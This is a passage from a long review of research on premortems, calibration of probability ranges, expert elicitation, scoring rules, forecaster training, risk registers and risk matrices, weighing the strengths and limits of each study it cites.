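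*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (later in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*, 2022), is the largest test of premortems and the most critical of the method. It reports three preregistered studies (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data) and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs (937 people), made fantasy football predictions (708), set themselves health goals (615) or solved anagrams (85, the pilot). Those doing a premortem imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

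The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias and warn that a technique for reducing one bias may make another worse.

Explanations that blame outside causes may still be right. A basketball prediction can easily fail because a player gets injured. In one of Klein's examples, executives explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project by the chief executive's retirement and a change in a government agency's policies. Even if a team can't prevent such events, it can prepare for them, for instance by winning support from more than one executive. The bias would do more harm if people stopped at "bad luck", because that gives them nothing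 to change. In Klein's method, other people in the room can point out a team's own mistakes, whereas the participants in these studies were individuals thinking about their own results.

None of these experiments shows that the lower confidence was better calibrated. A premortem that lowers a team's confidence from 80% to 60% improves its calibration if 60% of such plans succeed, but worsens it if 80% do. The flu plan and the password plan had no outcomes to compare with the students' confidence. The basketball games, football seasons and anagrams had outcomes, but Gandhi and colleagues' poster reports how confidence differed between the groups, not how it compared with people's performance.

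People are often too optimistic about when they will finish a project, so a drop in confidence may often be an improvement. But a premortem could also discourage a team whose expectations were already realistic. Walters and colleagues asked people to list unknowns and checked whether their confidence fell mainly on the topics where it had been too high. Nobody appears to have published the same check for premortems.

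### Are the extra reasons good ones?

*Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) studied 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. According to Dickinson's summary, auditors who used a premortem identified more potential frauds, and better ones, than those who used brainstorming.

Gallop and colleagues (2016) made a more detailed comparison with 101 experienced managers and engineers. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the same study. The researchers randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Every team received the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

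A panel of senior faculty members rated the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan had to score above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. Collins reports that the premortem teams produced significantly more high-quality risks and more effective changes. They were also better at finding "black swans", which are potentially catastrophic events that are hard to predict. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some such risks, so the panel could check which teams had found them.

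That check makes this the strongest evidence that premortems produce better reasons and not just more of them. But with four to six people per team, the study compared only roughly ten teams with ten others, all on one scenario. A dull but very likely risk could fail the quality test because it was not creative. And because the scenario had known missed risks, teams did well by finding problems, so the study can't show how many false alarms they would raise about a sound plan.

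The study also cannot show whether premortem teams benefited because they assumed failure or because the technique encouraged them to disagree. Gallop and colleagues credit the technique with bringing out different perspectives and countering "deliberate ignorance". Keysor and colleagues add another possible explanation, citing a review showing that people brainstorming in groups come up with fewer distinct ideas than people working separately. If working separately explains the benefit, a few minutes of silent writing might improve an ordinary risk meeting even if nobody assumed that the project had failed.

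EFCOG examined the records of 39 real premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. They produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. The registers of projects further along contained 425 risks, of which 313 (74%) came from premortems and 112 from later reviews of individual activities. EFCOG concludes that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but the 74% is weak evidence for this. The premortems came first, so they were credited with every obvious risk, even those that any other method would have found. EFCOG also found about the same mix of serious and minor risks in the later reviews as in the premortems.

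A longer list of risks is also not necessarily more useful. Project premortems at the site produced 34 risks on average, so the 19 projects whose registers EFCOG studied would have listed about 650 if they were typical, roughly twice the 313 that reached the registers. Some of the rest were probably duplicates, and people may have dismissed others with good reason.

Someone could also ask an AI system what might undermine its recommendation before it works through the problem. A recent experiment suggests caution about the answer. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked language models which factual questions would divide their forecasts of an event, then compared those questions with the ones on which many separate forecasts differed. The two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had randomly shuffled all the questions between them. This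 is a demanding standard, because random shuffling makes the two lists similar. Still, even models that had read all the scouting reports for a basketball game were poor at predicting which questions would divide their forecasts of it. The experiment did not test whether the questions the models named mattered to the real result.

### From a list to a changed plan

In Klein's procedure, the project manager hears every reason the team gives for the imagined failure and can change the plan. The engineers who worried about Challenger's O-rings had no such meeting with the managers responsible for the launch. But a manager who hears a reason doesn't have to act on it, and the evidence that premortems change what people do is mixed.

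The most encouraging result comes from a field experiment. *Premortem light*, a 2016 report from Michigan Tech, describes six unfamiliar outdoor challenges for cadets in the university's officer training programme. The report gives the number of cadets as 48, but the final number was 52. Small teams used a short premortem for half of the challenges and their usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans and significantly fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer overall. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one measured what people did with their plans. However, the cadets carried out their plans immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of work.

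Dickinson also describes a semester-long study of 187 undergraduates in six classes (Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford, 2017). After a premortem, student teams became better at seeing other people's perspectives and took steps to improve their results.

By contrast, Gandhi and colleagues found that participants who had done a premortem were no more likely to act, for example by doing more research or updating their predictions. The results may differ from the cadet study's because the cadets could change a plan they were about to carry out together, whereas more research may not improve a basketball prediction much. That explanation fits the health goals less well, since participants had chosen those goals themselves and could act on them.

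Real teams may also avoid the most painful changes. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams gave 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and proposed 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet "surprisingly few" teams scaled back their designs. Proposing a solution is easier than cutting levels the team wanted to make. Some teams may have been right to keep their plans. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what the teams would have done without a premortem.

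A discussion before starting might help even if nobody imagines failure. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team describes the result it wants, discusses what could help or hinder it, and makes a plan. In the experiment, 119 teams of three people had to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time. The results suggested that previews improve performance and communication. But the other teams had no preview, so the benefit could have come from talking about obstacles, imagining success or having a plan. A direct comparison with the premortem would be more informative, especially since the paper argues that aiming for success may energise a team more than avoiding failure.

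Recording the results of a premortem can create problems. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) recommends the technique for national security plans. Miller led a team that reviewed a couple of dozen US military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, and he reports that the team learned something new from every premortem. But he and Rosenblum warn that internal opponents could use the list of reasons for failure to attack a plan, that someone could leak it to the press or Congress, and that participants could use the exercise to weaken the plan. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This may make people more candid, and the lack of a record does little harm if the person who can change the plan is in the room. But nobody can later compare the reasons participants gave with what happened.

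No published study appears to have followed real projects with and without premortems to completion and compared the results. The cadet exercises come closest, but each was a brief challenge. Klein describes projects that changed course after a premortem, including the military software project, which became highly successful. But Klein invented the method and chose the examples, and we cannot know how the same projects would have gone without a premortem. The Savannah River Site has some of the data a better test would need. By 2017 it had almost eight years of premortem records, and comparing them with what later went wrong would show how many of the listed risks occurred and how many serious problems nobody had listed.

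## Stating probabilities and ranges, and being scored on them

A list of risks is hard to prove wrong, because an entry like "our supplier may deliver late" is true whether or not the supplier is late. If the team attaches probabilities, someone can check them against what happens. If the team gives 20 such entries a 30% chance each, about six should come true, and if 15 do, the team was far too optimistic.

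For quantities such as cost or time, people can state a range. When someone gives a 90% range, they believe it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. A single range may miss through bad luck, so researchers collect many and calculate the hit rate, the share that contain the true value. If a person is well calibrated, about 18 out of 20 such ranges should contain it. Provided the questions are independent, that person would get 14 or fewer hits only about 1% of the time.

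### Why 90% ranges are usually too narrow

The simplest method is to ask for a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, compared ranges for software work with the hours the work took. Students in 13 projects gave a 90% range for each activity, and on average 62% of their ranges contained the actual hours. For professionals in three industrial projects, the figures were 21%, 33% and 44%. The professionals had no set probability to aim for and understood only that the work was very unlikely to fall outside their limits, so their overconfidence can't be measured exactly. But more than half of the activities in each project fell outside, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely".

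The width of a range was also little help in judging how far to trust the estimate inside it, because wider ranges did not go with significantly larger errors in either group. A manager could widen every range by the same factor so that more outcomes fell inside, but the wider ranges might be useless for planning. In one industrial project, the average range would have had to grow from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate to include 90% of the outcomes.

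Ranges are narrow partly because people hardly take the stated probability into account. Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups of programming students, 105 in all, for a range on the same task, with a confidence level of 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% depending on the group. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the other three. If 0.8 was right for 50%, the 99% ranges should have been almost four times as wide, assuming a normal distribution. Each student saw only one level, and someone asked for both would probably give a wider range for 99% than for 50%.

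People also forget parts of the work. In another of these experiments, 20 professionals estimated a project that, unknown to them, their company had already completed in about 2,400 hours. Only two of their 90% ranges included the true figure. Both came from engagement managers, who deal with contracts and customers, and not from software developers or project managers. The developers had divided the job into detailed tasks, which makes it easy to leave some out, whereas people with less technical knowledge may have compared it with whole projects they remembered. This was a single project, but its leader recalled no exceptional problems that would explain the low estimates.

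A rule based on past projects avoids both problems. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory recommended a range from half to double the estimate once a team has specified the requirements. The range then narrows in stages to about 5% either side of the estimate after system testing. Jørgensen and colleagues think this rule would clearly have raised the hit rates in their studies, though they advise each organisation to derive the multipliers from its own records.

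### Giving every interval a probability

People may also fail to consider extreme values at all. The US mortgage company Freddie Mac once had an online calculator to help people decide whether to buy a home. It rejected any forecast that house prices would fall until December 2010, after years of falling prices. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) use this example in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* to introduce a method that makes people consider every possibility.

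1. The researcher divides all possible values into intervals, such as temperatures of 40–49°F, 50–59°F and so on, with open-ended intervals at the extremes.
2. The participant gives each interval a probability, which may be zero. The probabilities must add up to 100%.
3. A computer starts with the most likely interval and adds its neighbours until the total reaches 90%, taking only part of the last one if necessary.

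Suppose someone predicting a percentage assigns a probability of 8% to the interval 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. The three most likely intervals add up to 92%, so the computer slightly trims the highest of these, 71–80, to get a 90% range of 51 to about 79.

In three experiments, these calculated ranges had higher hit rates than the ones people stated directly:

| Question | Participants | Direct 90% range | Range from interval probabilities |
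|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh temperature in a month | 103 | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Washington temperature in a month | 116 | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Year US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54.3% | 76.9% |

In the first experiment, people were also asked separately for the low and high limits, with a probability for each. This produced exactly the same hit rate as asking for a 90% range. The new method did better mostly because its ranges were wider. For the presidents, they averaged 36 years, compared with 18 for the direct ranges. The midpoints were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments, so people had not become better at guessing the answer.

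The form may have caused some of the widening. People who see ten boxes may feel they should put something in most of them, even those they consider impossible. The second experiment hints at this, because finer intervals led to narrower ranges, although participants presumably knew just as much about the weather.

Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, avoided the problem by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered experiments, participants made a prediction, and some also assigned a probability to every interval of possible outcomes. All then rated how likely their prediction was to be right or close. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average, they gave their predictions a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but only 37.7% were. Those who had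 filled in the intervals were 4.3 percentage points more confident than the rest. Another experiment, with 1,816 people, found a similar increase whether participants made their prediction before or after filling in the intervals. In others, filling them in made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence. They suggest that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

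Yet most of the experiments that compared ranges found, as Haran and colleagues had, that the interval method produced wider ones. So the method can improve the range without making the forecaster humbler. That may be enough if someone else uses the range, for instance to set a budget reserve. If the forecaster also makes the decision and relies on a general feeling of confidence, the exercise could do harm. Haran and colleagues found that people gave wider direct ranges after practising with intervals, 20.8 years on average against 15.6, but Hu and Simmons could not replicate this in what they describe as a cleaner test.

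Alternatively, the researcher can supply the range, such as half to double the estimate, and ask the participant for the chance that the truth lies inside it. Jørgensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which this change removed the overconfidence. An adaptive version offers a narrower or wider range after each answer until the stated probability reaches the target. According to Haran and colleagues, this also reduced overconfidence, but people went back to narrow ranges when they next had to state one directly.

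People can also make their confidence ratings slightly more realistic by reviewing them. In *Improved realism of confidence for an episodic memory event*, Buratti and Allwood (2012) gave 200 people a short lesson on calibration, showed them a film of a theft and asked 40 questions about it. Participants then changed the confidence ratings they thought were least realistic, about 13 each on average. The small improvement in calibration came mainly from people lowering their confidence in wrong answers.

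### Panels of experts

Organisations may consult several experts when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure in time. Two well-known procedures set out how to question the experts and combine their answers.

The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the two limits. The organiser converts the ranges to a common confidence level and shows the group everyone's figures without names. The experts then discuss why their figures differ, so that they can share evidence and clear up misreadings of the question. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second set of answers, which reduces the pressure to agree, and the organiser averages these.

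Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives some experts more influence than others. Besides the real questions, the experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would on average have one true answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest.

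The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert did. Counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 give a score of about 0.62, and counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 give about 0.0001. The organiser sets the expert's weight by multiplying this score by a second one that is higher for narrower ranges. Because calibration scores differ so much, an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. One or two experts often get most of the weight.

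The software experiment with 20 professionals used neither procedure, but it shows what discussion can contribute. After estimating alone, the participants met in five teams of four, and each team agreed on a 90% range. Two of the five team ranges included the true figure, compared with two of the 20 individual ranges. The team ranges were no wider relative to the estimates, but they did better because the teams' best estimates were higher and so closer to the truth.

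Weighting experts by their scores on test questions makes sense only if people who did well before will do well again. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, provide some evidence that they do. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to give probabilities for world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The project put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams for the second. They beat every other group by a wide margin and showed no sign of falling back towards the average, as they would have if they had only been lucky. However, they now had each other's help and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, so their lead reflects effort and teamwork as well as past accuracy. In Cooke's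 method, experts who are well calibrated on the test questions may also not be well calibrated on the real ones, which are usually harder.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score has this property. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she says 70%, her expected score is

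0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Saying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Saying 50% also gives 0.25, so she can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

The gap between the stated probability and the outcome has to be squared. If the penalty were the gap itself, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%. That rule would reward people for claiming certainty whenever they thought an event more likely than not.

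A hit rate is not a proper score for ranges, because someone could reach exactly 90% by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one. Statisticians therefore use an interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside. If a project takes 13,000 hours, a range of 8,000 to 12,000 scores 4,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 24,000, while a range of 6,000 to 14,000 scores 8,000. Raising the upper limit by one hour always adds 1 point for width, and it removes 20 points of penalty if the project runs past the limit. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by raising the limit until the chance of running past it is one in 20, which is where the upper limit of a 90% range belongs.

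A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who want a good average score. If only first place wins a prize, forecasters can benefit from gambling on extreme probabilities, since a bold forecaster who gets lucky will beat a careful one. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers the same amount regardless of accuracy, but it published leaderboards.

When forecasters aren't scored, people still judge them, and may prefer narrow ranges to more reliable ones. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals the estimates of two imaginary developers for the same five tasks, along with the hours the tasks took. Both developers claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges that contained three of the five results, and the other gave wide ranges that contained four. Thirty-five of the professionals said they would prefer the narrow ranges as a project manager, and two chose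 the wide ones. Most also thought the developer with narrow ranges knew more about the tasks. Getting three out of five is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly about 8% of the time. But the preference was so lopsided that the hit rates seem to have had little influence on it.

In a second scenario, the two developers gave the same five ranges, three of which contained the actual value. One developer claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. Fifteen professionals preferred the first developer's estimates and 14 preferred the second's, so stating the more accurate confidence level, 60%, brought no advantage. Developers seem to expect such reactions. One told the researchers that very wide ranges would be "interpreted as a total lack of competence".

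Many organisations do not have the data to calculate a score. Jørgensen and colleagues examined more than 100 industrial projects in six organisations, looking for some to study. About 30% had given ranges for individual activities, but only three projects had recorded the hours in a form that could be compared with the ranges.

### Feedback for forecasters and finance chiefs

Researchers have repeatedly found a few groups of professionals to be well calibrated, including weather forecasters predicting rain, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that these groups make many predictions of the same kind, learn the results almost immediately, and have a record to compare their predictions with. A forecaster who gives the chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year.

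Chief financial officers (CFOs) have far fewer chances to learn. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed ten years of a quarterly survey of US finance executives, most of them CFOs. The executives forecast the return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, over the next year. They also gave an 80% range, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low end and a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed the high end. Only 36.3% of more than 13,300 ranges contained the actual return.

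All the executives who answered in the same quarter were predicting the same number, so their thousands of forecasts over ten years covered only about ten separate yearly returns, two of which could have been highly unusual. The width of the ranges is therefore more convincing evidence. It averaged 14.5 percentage points, whereas the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave ranges wider than that. Even in the calmest quarters, the hit rate reached only 59%. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey replied, so finance chiefs in general may be better or worse than those who did.

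Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt. Ben-David and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence caused the higher investment and debt.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual executives to see whether they learned. The executives' mean forecast and the mean return were both about 5%, but in the surveys added since 2011 their ranges contained the actual return 24.0% of the time, even less often than before. After a miss, executives widened their next range by an average of 2.0 points, from 12.3 points. At that rate, someone would need about 14 misses to reach the 40.6-point range implied by returns since 1950. But the adjustments shrank from 3.0 points after the first miss to nothing by the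 ninth. Executives whose ranges were narrowest relative to the outcomes at the start widened them least, by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the best calibrated.

A rational person who began with a strong but mistaken belief that the market is calm would behave in roughly this way, treating one surprising year as an exception. One year's result also gives little information about how wide a range should be. The executives stated a range every quarter without learning to state better ones. They could all look up the return, but the results came too slowly to show them a pattern, and perhaps they had no reason to look for one.

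### What an hour of training can do

The Good Judgment Project tested whether training improved forecasts of real events. At the start of the first year of its forecasting tournament, it randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to one of two courses lasting about 45 minutes. The more effective course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. Volunteers worked alone or in teams and could update their forecasts until each question closed. Typical questions asked whether a leader would leave office by a certain date.

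Mellers and colleagues report average Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages while a question was open. They use Brier's original, doubled scale, on which a 50% forecast for a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
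| Year 2, alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, in teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.02 to 0.04. It helped second-year teams only in the middle period. The project continued for two more years, and in each of the four years trained people working alone scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. The gains were modest but lasted for months after a very short course. An improvement of 0.04 equals 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. For yes-or-no questions, under the rule for protection decisions described earlier, that would save users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly an average of 1% of what they stand to lose.

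Trained forecasters improved in both calibration and resolution, so they became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones and didn't just lower their confidence. All groups remained somewhat overconfident, especially when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

A better forecasting method can still score worse on a single question, so an organisation that judges its forecasters by one event can draw the wrong lesson. In 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with past events, and lowered the figure as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a clash.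 Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

The experiment could not isolate the effect of scoring, because every volunteer aimed for a low Brier score and could see their own. Mellers and colleagues credit this feedback for some of the good calibration. Yet experience alone did not make volunteers who returned for another year significantly more accurate than newcomers. The volunteers were also unusual in that they all had at least a bachelor's degree, had taken about two hours of tests to enter, and chose which questions to answer. Employees who must fill in a probability on a form may put in less effort.

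Training can also reduce biases among professional risk analysts, although it is less clear whether their forecasts improve. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested over half of the national risk analysts in one European country, along with master's students in related subjects. The 40-minute training session consisted of a lecture on biases and a group exercise adapted from the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterwards, the 56 analysts and 116 students with usable answers showed less confirmation bias, meaning they were less inclined to look for and favour evidence that supported what they already believed. This held for questions about national risks as well as general ones.

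Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement could be due to practice with the first test, even though the second used different questions. The second test also came right after the session, so it could not show whether the effect lasted. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure forecast accuracy. Analysts who search more fairly for evidence should make better forecasts, but the size of the benefit is unknown. It would be hard to measure from national risk assessments alone, because governments produce them only about once every five years and they cover rare events such as nuclear accidents. Analysts would also need to forecast more frequent events, such as floods or power cuts over the next few months, to learn within a reasonable time whether their probabilities were any good.

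## Risk registers and safety files inside organisations

Few organisations score their employees' forecasts, but many keep a risk register, usually a spreadsheet with a row for each risk. The register should keep people aware of a doubt for months or years after the meeting where someone raised it, but they can also record the doubt there and carry on as before.

### One entry, from workshop to closure

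Saffin and Laryea (2012), in *The use of risk registers by project managers*, interviewed ten construction project managers from seven UK organisations. Nine of the managers start with a workshop to brainstorm risks. In a workshop for a new school, for example, an engineer might mention that there may be an old fuel tank under the site.

Someone first has to describe the risk. The managers often named "ground conditions" as a key risk, but on its own that phrase would fit almost any building site. A better description gives a cause, an event and an effect: "The site used to be a bus garage and nobody has surveyed its east side, so a digger could hit a buried tank, which would stop work for six weeks." A reader can tell from this that the team needs to find out whether there is a tank under the east side.

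The team then rates the risk. The managers said teams generally multiply a probability score by a severity score and colour the result green, amber or red. All ten found colour helpful, and one said it highlights the main risks to focus on. But if the tank scores 2 out of 5 for probability and 4 for severity, its score of 8 might make it amber, and a team that discusses only red entries will not discuss it again.

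Next, the entry needs an owner who is responsible for dealing with it. This step may matter more than the rating. De Bakker (2009), in *Risk management does (not) contribute to project success*, interviewed four people who had worked on a large software project at an international food company. All except the users' representative said risk management had influenced the result, and they thought naming an owner for each risk had a strong influence because it got people to act. Risk reports had less influence because the project underused them, so only a small group felt responsible for the risks. This was one project, and the interviewees judged it generously, since all four considered it a success although some users had to go back to sending faxes.

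The owner of the fuel tank risk might write "monitor ground conditions", which requires no spending and changes nothing. Suppose a £5,000 survey would prevent a £100,000 delay. Under the cost-loss rule, the survey is worth buying if the chance of a tank is above 5%. To apply the rule, the team needs to know what probability a score of 2 stands for. The owner also needs access to the money to buy the survey.

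Project teams generally review the register every month. A review helps if someone brings new information, such as an old map of the garage, and the team changes the rating or the plan. If the team only confirms that the entry is still there, the review is a formality. The owner should close the entry when the survey finds no tank or the digging is over. If the owner closes it as soon as someone orders the survey, nobody looks for the result. Mulloy did similar damage by waiving the Challenger launch constraint six times, which left it on record but let the shuttles keep flying.

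Most of the ten managers considered registers essential to their work. Saffin and Laryea still call for research into how far registers help to control risks, which is reasonable because interviews with satisfied users can establish little about that.

### What a rating grid can get wrong

Teams usually combine likelihood and severity scores into a priority using a risk matrix, a grid with one score on each axis. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* still lists these grids among the most widely used tools for assessing risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that little research had tested whether they improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can make decisions worse.

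Take the simplest grid, which splits both likelihood and severity at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A risk is low if it falls below 0.5 on both, high if it falls above on both, and medium otherwise. A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 is low. One with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.10 is medium. Yet their expected losses, probability times severity, are

0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 and 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055

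so the "low" risk is nearly four times as large.

Errors like this can be common. Suppose that more severe hazards are less likely, with each hazard's probability and severity adding up to 0.75. All the low-rated hazards then have expected losses between 0.125 and 0.141, and all the medium-rated ones have expected losses below 0.125. Someone who used the grid to judge whether a low-rated or a medium-rated hazard had the larger expected loss would be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. This is why Cox calls grids "worse than useless" for some sets of risks. It is plausible that more severe hazards are less likely, because organisations have usually worked hardest to make their worst accidents rare.

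*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example that Cox and colleagues based on a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the first leak's severity is rated negligible, so it comes out as a medium risk and the second as a high one. Yet the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, over five times as much as the second. The matrix fails here because people rate the severity of a single spill. The second leak's high rating might still be right if ten pounds at once could reach a river and an ounce could not.

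Grids also lose information. On the simplest one, you can be sure which of two risks is larger only if one is rated high and the other low. If risks were spread evenly over the grid, that would be true of one random pair in eight. Cox says typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of pairs.

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used Canadian data to try a grid on twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but those rated medium still had higher calculated risks than those rated low. The researchers found a reversal only after adding four invented data points. Two of these were rated medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10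 was rated low. The grid did lose detail in the real data, where the low category included risks that differed a thousandfold.

Multiplying the numbers directly isn't a complete solution either. In the transfusion study, it makes Epstein-Barr virus (90) 900 times as great a risk as HIV (0.1). This result depends on the researchers treating one HIV infection as equal in severity to a thousand Epstein-Barr infections. A different ratio could change the ranking, and a grid's coloured squares don't show which ratio was chosen. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that grids should inform decisions but not determine them.

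Multiplying scores can also rank risks wrongly when each step on a scale stands for a multiple of the one before. In the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country, each likelihood category is five times as high as the last. If severity rose the same way, a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 2 would score 6, while a rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and severity 5 would score only 5. Yet the catastrophe's expected loss would be five times as large.

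Readers also struggle with such scales. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues reported two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard grid correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions comparing flood risks, while those who read a short paragraph of text instead averaged 7.2, which was not significantly different. In the second, people who saw the categories labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for those who saw them labelled 1 to 5. That is a large gain from changing four labels on each axis, although people who saw the new labels still got over 40% of the questions wrong.

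### Why managers ignore risks they know about

An accurate risk rating cannot improve a decision if the manager ignores it. *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management* (Kutsch and Hall, 2010) reports interviews with 18 IT project managers and senior team members, mostly about projects that had run into unusual difficulty. It describes four ways in which people treated known risks as irrelevant.

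Some risks seemed off-topic. One manager's team had looked for risks that were easy to identify but not serious, because a late lorry is much easier to describe than a difficult colleague. People could not agree on other risks, especially when a project brought together rival firms that did not trust each other. Some risks were taboo, and managers bidding for work kept quiet about them because a competitor who sounded more confident might win the contract. One "didn't want to be the doomsayer". Some managers also regarded risks as a kind of fiction until they happened. Prevention is hard to justify because the spending is visible immediately, but there is nothing to show for it if the problem never occurs.

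A better form would help with only some of these cases. Prompts about staff and customers could widen the range of topics, and agreed probability scales could reduce disagreements. But a bidder who stays silent about risks to win a contract is responding to incentives, which the client could change by asking every bidder to price the same list of risks. Waiting until a problem occurs can also be sensible if it will still be cheap to fix.

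Kutsch and Hall chose extreme cases, so their interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. Three of the 18 projects had no formal risk management. In some others it had shrunk to what one manager called "putting a tick in the box".

### Do projects turn out better?

It is hard to tell whether registers help by comparing projects with and without them, because careful managers may both keep better registers and run better projects, while dangerous projects may get the most thorough registers and still go badly. De Bakker's 2009 paper mentions studies that linked risk management to more punctual delivery and fewer failed tasks, but judges the evidence as a whole to be "anecdotal". Much of that evidence assumed that managers follow the textbook procedure, but other research showed that they skip steps. De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann (2010) also found weak support for a benefit in their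 review, *Does risk management contribute to IT project success?*

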